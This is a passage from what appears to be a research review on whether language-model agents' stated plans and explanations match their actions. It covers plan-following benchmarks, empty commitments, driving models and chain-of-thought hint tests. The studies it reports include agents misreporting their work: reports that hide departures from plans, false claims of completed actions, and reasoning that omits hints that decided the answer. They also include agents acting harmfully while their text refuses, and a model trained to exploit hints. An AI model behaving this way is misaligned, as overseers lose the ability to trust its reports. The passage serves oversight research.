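A longer plan may also be harder to find. The standard NLA reads one layer at one token, so it can miss steps that the model stores elsewhere. Reading every token takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's transcript can easily be longer.

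A suitable test could use a task like the parcel one. Before a language-model agent acted, an NLA would describe the agent's activations, and a program would compare any steps mentioned with the agent's later actions. A second program would predict the steps from the task description alone. The NLA's text would have to match the agent's actions better than this prediction, since anybody who reads about a locked door and a key can predict a trip to the office.

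The researchers could then edit the description, replacing the key route with the loading bay, and steer the agent with the difference between the two versions. If the text had captured a plan, several actions should change together, so that the agent leaves the key where it is, picks up the parcel and sets off for the loading bay. If the agent started saying "loading bay" but still went to fetch the key, the edit would have changed its wording without changing its plan.

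## Do agents carry out the plans they state?

A language-model agent can write out its plan before it acts, so researchers can compare the plan with a log of its actions without decoding its activations. Studies from 2026 that did this found results ranging from almost perfect agreement to almost none. The results depend a lot on how far ahead the agent commits itself and how the researchers match words to actions.

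### Longer plans are kept less often

Oota and colleagues tested three language models on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bugs from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). Each agent declared a plan and then acted in the generic loop, which doesn't enforce it. A program checked every run in three stages:

1. It removes any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action.
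2. It matches the remaining steps to the logged actions, using rules written for each set of tasks.
3. It counts the plan as kept only if it can match every step in the declared order. The agent may take extra actions in between.

For example, one agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit two countertops to find the mug, but the extra visit doesn't count as departing from the plan.

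The table gives the percentage of plans that the agents kept, by number of declared steps. Some of the figures for long plans are based on very few cases.

| Tasks | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
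| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
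| | Gemma-4-26B | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the three benchmarks other than WebArena, but Gemma followed only 12% of its plans on SWE-bench. Rates are higher on WebArena, which the paper attributes to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But its table gives WebArena averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, similar to the other benchmarks. For plans of four or more steps, every model also had its highest rate on WebArena, so plan length can't be the only reason.

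Part of the decline with length follows from the all-or-nothing rule. An agent with an independent 80% chance of following each step would follow 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of five-step plans and 0.8⁹ ≈ 13% of nine-step plans. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web are close to this pattern, so it may have followed each step as reliably in long plans as in short ones. On ALFWorld, the decline is steeper than this calculation predicts.

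The percentages also depend on what counts as keeping a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The program's κ with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34, so it did roughly as well as a person at a task on which people often disagree. The trend with length is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

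### Software that enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate program, called an executor, for each of four types of plan. The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks that DeepSeek-V4 solved when it had to use the same executor for every task.

| Type of plan | How the executor runs it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as background only | Generic loop | 0.48 |
| Predefined | Follows a fixed list of steps and never changes it | 0.56 |
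| Sequential | Runs one step, observes the result and revises the rest | 0.63 |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to workers | 0.84 |
| Search | Runs several candidate plans from a fresh start and has a judge pick the best run | 0.92 |

The rise from 0.48 to 0.92 therefore comes from using Search on every task. When the model chose the plan type itself, success was 0.72.

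Search has an advantage because it makes about three attempts per task. As a test, a generic loop without a plan ran three times on each task, and the same judge chose the best run. Success was 0.53, or 0.60 if a task counted as solved whenever any of the three runs solved it. Extra attempts therefore explain only part of the gain. On SWE-bench, the best executor for the same model raised success from 0.36 to 0.44.

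Sticking to a plan was not enough to produce the large gains, since the predefined executor follows its plan most rigidly and improved success least. Enforcing the order of the steps also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them, so someone who approved such a plan would often see only part of it carried out. DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its hierarchical plan within its action limit in 37% of ALFWorld tasks and 0.5% of SWE-bench tasks.

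Search is also hard to use outside a simulation, because it resets the environment before each attempt. A robot that has delivered a parcel by one route can't undo the delivery to try another.

### When leaving the plan makes sense

If the parcel robot came back with the key and found the lab door already open, it should skip the unlocking step, but a check like the one above would still count the plan as broken.

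Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, looked at when departures help. They analyzed 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models. The plan came from the agent's instructions rather than from the agent itself. In its standard form, it told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, write a patch and validate it. The researchers scored compliance as

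PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3),

where PPC is the share of planned phases that occur, POC is the share that occur in the right order, and PPF falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that tries to reproduce the bug before looking for the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1, ¾ and 1, which gives 0.91.

For two of the models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard, which looks like good judgement. The standard plan sometimes hindered the models. They wrote a faulty test for the bug and kept changing the patch to pass it, whereas without a plan they skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues caution that the models may have seen some of these fixes in training.

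Other departures look more like forgetting. When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems, and DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) identifies another cause in systems where one model plans and another acts. The two models' estimates of the current state of the environment can differ, more often when one model is much more capable than the other.

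*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) examined plans that agents write themselves. Language models played the strategy game Civilization VI and kept a diary that included concrete actions they planned for the next five to ten turns. The study scored 142 of these commitments from 13 games, giving full credit for those carried out within ten turns and half credit for partial execution. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored between 48% and 66%. The combined score was 41% after five turns, 58% after ten and 63% after twenty, so some actions were late, but many had still not happened after twenty turns.

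Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't separate poor follow-through from sensible replanning. For example, an attack may well make a planned building pointless. But one of the broken commitments was to check how close the players were to winning, which takes a single query, and it is hard to think of a development that would make this unwise. Such a check could have predicted 20 defeats at least 20 turns ahead. In 8 of them, the agent didn't make one in the last 20 turns.

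Even a sensible change makes the original explanation false, so an agent that changes its plan should report the change. Coding agents don't do this reliably, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and compared the agent's plan, its log of actions and its final report. They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. For a plan P and a log L, they define divergence as

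Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where |P| is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both. If the agent plans to read, write and run, but reads, runs and then writes, the longest common sequence has two steps and the divergence is ⅓.

The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. On the whole, they were no closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A developer who reads only the report is therefore most likely to miss large changes of plan.

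This measure is coarse because editing the wrong file still counts as writing. It can also be unclear what the plan was. In 535 sessions, the agent both filled in a task list and described its plan in prose, but the two overlapped little. The task list usually covered the whole request, while the prose covered the next few steps.

### One decision at the poker table

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) found much closer agreement in a poker simulator. The agents wrote out their reasoning, stated a decision on a separate line and then submitted their move. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

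Wang also tried to recover the decision from the reasoning text with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "should raise". It reported contradictions in 26% of cases for Claude and 22% for Gemini. Most of these were not real, because a player who weighs several moves mentions all of them, and the program often picked the wrong one.

The weaker link was between the reasoning and the decision. In a second experiment, the agents had to write down two numbers and a rule before deciding. The first number was their equity, which is the estimated chance of winning the hand. The second was the pot odds, the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment. If it costs 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60 ≈ 0.167. The rule was to:

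- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- call otherwise.

In one case, Claude put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just written down required a raise, since 0.42 is more than 0.217, but Claude decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength".

Wang compared Claude's decisions with a reference based on simulated equity and examined 653 errors. About 38% came from poor estimates of equity, 33% from misapplying the rule and 29% from borderline cases. Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Mistakes in comparing two numbers should go both ways, so a preference for caution better explains the pattern. When the instructions told Claude to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Misapplications made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

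It is less clear that Claude misapplied its own rule, because the instructions dictated the line that states it, and Claude may have copied the rule without accepting it. A good player wouldn't raise every time the rule requires it, and the remark about marginal strength may have been closer to the real reason for the call. If so, only the remark was a faithful part of the explanation. Either way, an observer who read only the numbers and the rule would have predicted the wrong move.

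### Why the two results differ

Wang's agents almost always did what they had said, while those in Oota and colleagues' study usually did not follow their whole plan. Small errors adding up over several steps can't explain the difference. If an agent had an independent 1.8% chance of breaking each commitment, it would still follow a seven-step plan about 88% of the time (0.982⁷). The agents in Oota and colleagues' study followed between 4% and 64% of their six- and seven-step plans.

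Timing probably explains much of the difference. A poker agent states its decision and makes its move in the same reply, so it learns nothing in between and has little chance to forget. An agent doing household chores gets new information after every action, and its plan ends up further back in a growing record of events. Measurement error may also contribute. Wang's simple text parser made the agents look far less reliable than they were, and the program that checked the longer plans also had to match free text to actions. But in *CivBench*, a person who relabelled 100 commitments agreed with the automatic labels 92% of the time, and the agents still left many commitments unfulfilled. The gap for longer plans is therefore real, though its size is uncertain.

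Even when an agent acts soon after stating a plan, its words and actions may not match. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which language models made substantive tool calls during safety tests. In 8.6% of them, the model took a harmful action while its text refused or objected on ethical grounds. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls, so the test couldn't measure whether their words and actions matched.

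Asking an agent how committed it is also doesn't help much in predicting whether it will follow its rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge scored agents' promises to follow their rules from 1 to 5. All three models scored at least 4 in every run, but then broke the rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the promises were strong in every run, they couldn't be used to predict when an agent would break the rules.

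### Promises an agent cannot keep

Sometimes a program can tell that a statement is false before the agent has had a chance to act on it. If the language model behind the parcel robot's chat window runs only when somebody writes to it, it can't keep the promise "I'll tell you when the parcel arrives." Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They distinguish three reasons for failure:

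- The agent lacks the **capability**, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- The **time** is wrong, as when it promises a reminder for tomorrow but won't be running then.
- The promise depends on **somebody else**, as when it says a colleague will call but has no way to ask one.

An agent may also promise something it can do but take no action to do it. For example, an agent with a reminder tool may say "I'll remind you at 9 am" and never call the tool. Checking for this is similar to checking preconditions in a symbolic plan, because it requires only the current reply and a list of what the agent can do.

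Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for later action to four small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies failed. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower failure rate of 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked.

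These rates are approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and flagged more failures than human reviewers did. After a correction for this, the rate for the small models is still at least 31.5%. About half of the requests came from hand-written templates, which produced failures more often than real commands to voice assistants did (52% versus 26%).

The researchers tried three remedies. In the table, over-refusal means declining a request the agent could have fulfilled, and all changes are in percentage points.

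| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or admit that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite it if it fails | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting gave the best results. It makes the text honest by removing the promise of a reminder, but the agent is no more useful because it still hasn't set one. With a scheduler available, the small models failed to make the call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2%.

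### Cars that reason in words

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images into movements for a robot or car. Some write out their reasoning first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action, from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the action. Training a car's model to write about the road might improve its driving, even if the model doesn't choose its path for the reasons it writes down.

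In their system, the model receives an observation o and writes three pieces of text. These are a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the next move (z₂) and the manoeuvre itself (z₃), such as keeping in lane or turning right. It then produces an action a, which is a path of future positions. In a faithful model, each stage should depend only on the one before it:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a.

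To state this as a causal condition, the researchers consider what would happen if somebody overwrote one piece of text, zₖ, with a different one, z′ₖ:

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)].

The left side is the probability of an action after the change. The right side is that action's average probability when the model writes the remaining text from z′ₖ onwards and acts only on the final manoeuvre in that text. If somebody changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, and the camera image must not cause it to return to its lane except through the written manoeuvre.

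This condition is very strict. "Keep lane" doesn't describe how sharply the road bends, so a car that steers well must also use the image to plan its path. Such a car would fail the condition even if its words determined the manoeuvre. A more realistic test would be to change the stated manoeuvre and check whether the actual one changes.

### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues consider interventions on the text generally impractical as a training objective, so they check whether the parts of an explanation are consistent with each other. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the car's lane and the next lane is clear.

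| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The text describes a clear lane |
| Description and justification | "A tree blocks the lane, so I can continue" |
| Justification and manoeuvre | "I must go around the tree", then "keep lane" |
| Manoeuvre and path | "Change lanes", but the path goes straight on |
| Justification and path | "I must slow down before going around", but the car changes lanes at full speed |

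An explanation must pass all five checks. The last check compares two stages that aren't adjacent, because a path can match the short name of a manoeuvre without matching the reason for it.

The researchers argue that every faithful model would pass if the judge were perfect, since each stage would come from the one before. Passing is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a network could compute the path directly from the image and separately write text to match. Its text and path would look exactly like those of a faithful model. Only an intervention could reveal the difference, such as changing the text and checking whether the path changes too.

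Necessity also depends on the model drawing sensible conclusions. A car that always brakes *because* it has written "the road is clear" would meet the causal condition, since its explanation reflects how it decides, but its bad reasoning would make it fail the checks.

### Does training make the explanations better?

In a preliminary study, Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models. One had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the other had been trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged the text each version wrote for 200 scenes. After the further training, the planned path was often closer to the expert's even when the text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. The link between good text and good driving was therefore weak, although 200 scenes split into several categories are too few to settle the question.

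They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to carry out the five checks. Its training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. The researchers used Pinocchio's scores as part of the reward for a driving model, which they trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

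| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks | Justification matched path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for text that agrees with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward for accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent explanations, but its path error was about 4% higher than with training for accurate paths alone. Almost four in ten explanations still failed at least one check. Gemini also judged the final results, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to write what Gemini rates highly. The scores measure consistency, so they don't show that the text gained more influence over the path.

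### Adding a hazard to the picture

The last experiment is closer to a causal test. The researchers had Gemini edit 66 scenes to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path were each an appropriate response to the hazard, and whether the text gave the hazard as the reason for the response.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, with the right reason |
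|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained to agree with expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report that their model scored 1.6 times as high as Alpamayo on the combined measure, but the difference is about five scenes to three, which could easily be chance. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, so the low scores are weak evidence of how they would respond to real hazards.

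The model trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but addressed the hazard in its text in only 12. In at least nine scenes, it therefore changed its path for a hazard that its text had not addressed. If Gemini judged these cases correctly, information from the image influenced the path without passing through the written reasons.

When the researchers added a cyclist, the model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but planned to steer without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would brake, and planned to brake. The researchers compared only planned paths, so none of the models had to continue driving after its decision.

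## How is faithfulness tested when there is no symbolic plan?

When an agent has no written plan to compare its explanation with, researchers can test faithfulness by changing the agent's input (such as by adding a cyclist to a car's camera image), its reasoning text or its activations. They can also measure, without intervening, whether its explanations help an observer predict what it does. Most of these tests come from research on question answering, where the only action is choosing an answer.

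### Predicting behaviour from the explanation

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps an observer predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor P sees an input x, the model's answer y and a related input x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. It then guesses again after reading the explanation e:

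first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares the share of correct guesses with the explanation (A₁) and without it (A₀):

gain = A₁ − A₀

normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If an observer predicts 60 of 100 actions correctly without explanations and 70 with them, the gain is 0.10. The normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of the errors.

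The study covered 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of related questions, such as whether two patients who differ in one or two features have heart disease. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11% to 37%. Averaged over the models, the normalized gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

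To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain.

Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the two groups changed places, it swerved into the men, contrary to its explanation.

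Karvonen and colleagues, who had traced a coding error to misleading parameter names, got less favourable results with behaviours from real conversations. They trained models to give explanations like those the researchers had reached by editing prompts. The models' explanations helped weak predictors foresee the effects of other edits, but misled strong predictors with specific claims that were often wrong.

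The type of task may explain some of this disagreement. A patient record has a short list of features that could matter, whereas any phrase in a conversation might. Strong predictors also have less to gain from an explanation, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did not use the most capable models available as predictors.

The two studies' results also conflict on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. The advantage of a model's own explanations suggests they do. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on data about the behaviour of one of them, the other learned to predict that behaviour just as well.

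### Good predictions for the wrong reason

An observer can also predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, a predictor that knew only the task and the names of the classes was right more than 70% of the time. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the predictor must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any examples of the classifier's behaviour.

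The quality of the explanations made little difference. In a profession task, one method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another reported only that words such as "professor" and "faculty" counted against "dentist". Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method's explanations. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

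Comparing predictions with and without the explanation, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, controls for what the predictor already knew, but it doesn't prevent leakage, where the explanation reveals the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a written explanation can leak the answer if the predictor reads it during the test. *ConSim* (2025), the protocol that Poché and colleagues examined, therefore shows explanations only while the predictor is learning, and can replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0".

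Poché and colleagues got around both precautions by giving each class's real name as its "explanation", which revealed what the labels stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. This method beat every other concept-based method they tested. They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names.

An explanation leaks when it gives away the agent's action. When an agent explains its plan, this is a fault only if the test is meant to measure reasons. A statement of intent such as "I will take the key" should give the action away. But a false reason can give it away too, as when a robot invents a flood in the loading bay. To test the reason, the observer has to predict what the robot would do if the loading bay were dry.

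An explanation can also be highly predictive even when the policy it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that a model refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the explanation is true, an auditor can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept.

### Changing a factor and looking for a mention

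An input test checks the stated reason more directly. Researchers alter one factor in the input, see whether the action changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) defines two variables for this test. Influence I is 1 if the alteration changes the action and 0 otherwise. Mention M is 1 if the explanation refers to the altered factor and 0 otherwise.

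Suppose researchers alter one factor in each of 100 inputs to an agent, with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action changed (40) | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Action did not change (60) | 15 | 45 | 25% |

The explanation mentions a factor equally often whether or not it mattered, so a mention tells the reader nothing about influence. The correlation between I and M shows this:

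φ = (10 × 45 − 30 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 25 × 75) = 0

If the explanations instead mentioned the factor in 30 of the 40 cases where the action changed and in 6 of the other 60, φ would be about 0.66, with 1 being a perfect match.

Many studies use only the first row, and would report that the agent acknowledged 25% of the influential factors. An agent could score 100% on this measure by listing every possible factor every time, but its readers would still not know which ones mattered.

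The test result also depends on which details are altered. If the parcel robot avoids the loading bay because the route through it is slow and icy, and either reason would be enough, removing only the ice won't change the robot's choice. The test would then classify the ice as having no influence, even though it would keep the robot away on a faster route.

### Hints in exam questions

The best-known input tests give a language model a hint about the answer to a question. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contained examples that biased the model towards an answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought gave other reasons for it and did not mention the examples.

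Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, seemed likely to be more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that the reason lies in what their training rewards. Developers had usually trained earlier models to produce responses that people like, including the reasoning, which encourages reasoning that looks good. DeepSeek-R1's main training rewarded correct answers and ignored the reasoning steps.

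*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not have clearly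 higher rates.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young points to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different criteria for an acknowledgement. The criteria alone can make a large difference, as Young's results with two classifiers show:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword rules and three other models |
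|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Any reference to the professor satisfied the keyword rules, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, sets it aside and then reaches the same answer would pass the keyword test but fail Claude's.

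People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler possibility is that the models left out the hints because the prompt asked for exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The three small models they tested failed to mention influential hints in at least 80% of cases. In a further test on the same texts, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases labelled unfaithful for omitting the hint, and in up to 60%. So the text often contributed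 to the answer despite omitting the hint. A hint can influence the answer through the text without being mentioned in it, for example by affecting which facts the model brings up.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach 89% by this measure (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally reads one response. They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but someone who needs to know whether the professor's opinion decided the answer still can't find out from the text.

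### Changing the reasoning text

Text tests leave the question alone and alter what the model has written about it. Lanham and colleagues tried four alterations on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer
- inserting a mistake and having the model continue from there
- replacing the reasoning with rows of dots
- paraphrasing the beginning and having the model write the rest.

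In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered number from its reasoning even though the question still said 24%.

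This reliance varied widely between tasks. Cutting the reasoning short changed more than 60% of answers to algebra problems, but less than 10% of answers in three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly reduced accuracy, which is evidence against information being hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, probably because the larger model could often answer without reasoning.

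An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. The model may have solved the problem internally in the way it describes, which would make the text accurate but unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the internal process, so they could not tell how often this happened.

For an agent, the same test can replace one step of the reasoning and let everything after it run again. *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes the outcome as

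a\* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s\*ₙ),

where q is the task, s′ₖ is a thought that contradicts the original step k, and the starred steps are the ones the agent writes afterwards. Comparing a\* with the original outcome shows whether the step mattered.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone over several turns. The agents were occasionally told that a file's lock had been switched, but not its new state, so they had to work it out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning.

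The researchers then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one file's lock was different. The agent acted on that text, even though it contradicted the agent's actual history. Dots, reasoning from an unrelated episode and even an accurate table of the locks did not give the agent the benefit that its own reasoning did. So in this task, the content of the text largely determines the action.

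Whether a text shows what an agent will do also depends on when it was written. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but the agent then received a message that the lock had been switched. When the agent kept the note but didn't reason again, it moved the locked file in 31 cases. When it did reason again, it still moved the file in 21, each time after wrongly concluding that the file was unlocked. The new reasoning in those 21 cases was wrong about the file, but it accurately showed what the agent was about to do and why. The old notes did not show what the agent would do if it reasoned again.

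The main weakness of tests that alter an agent's written reasoning is that the agent didn't write the altered text. An agent that acts on an inserted thought may just follow whatever text it is given, and its normal reasoning could still omit something that influenced the agent, such as a professor's opinion.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can also change the network's activations directly, as in the experiments that made a Sokoban agent take a longer route or made Claude end a line with "mouse". If the behaviour changes as the decoded plan predicts, that is direct evidence that the altered activations influence it. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could read from an agent's activations how firmly it had decided, but editing those activations did not reliably change what it did. Replacing part of its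 reasoning text or inserting one suggested action did strongly change its preference. The edit to the activations may have been in the wrong place, or the agent may not use the decoded information. A good reconstruction score wouldn't show whether it does, because the score doesn't measure influence on behaviour.

### Training models to pass the test

Cheah and colleagues turned the input test into a training method in July 2026. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned the insertion exactly when it had changed the answer:

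r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose between kindness and a wish to take credit as the motive. The explanation should mention secrecy if adding "secretly" switches the model's answer from kindness to a wish to take credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

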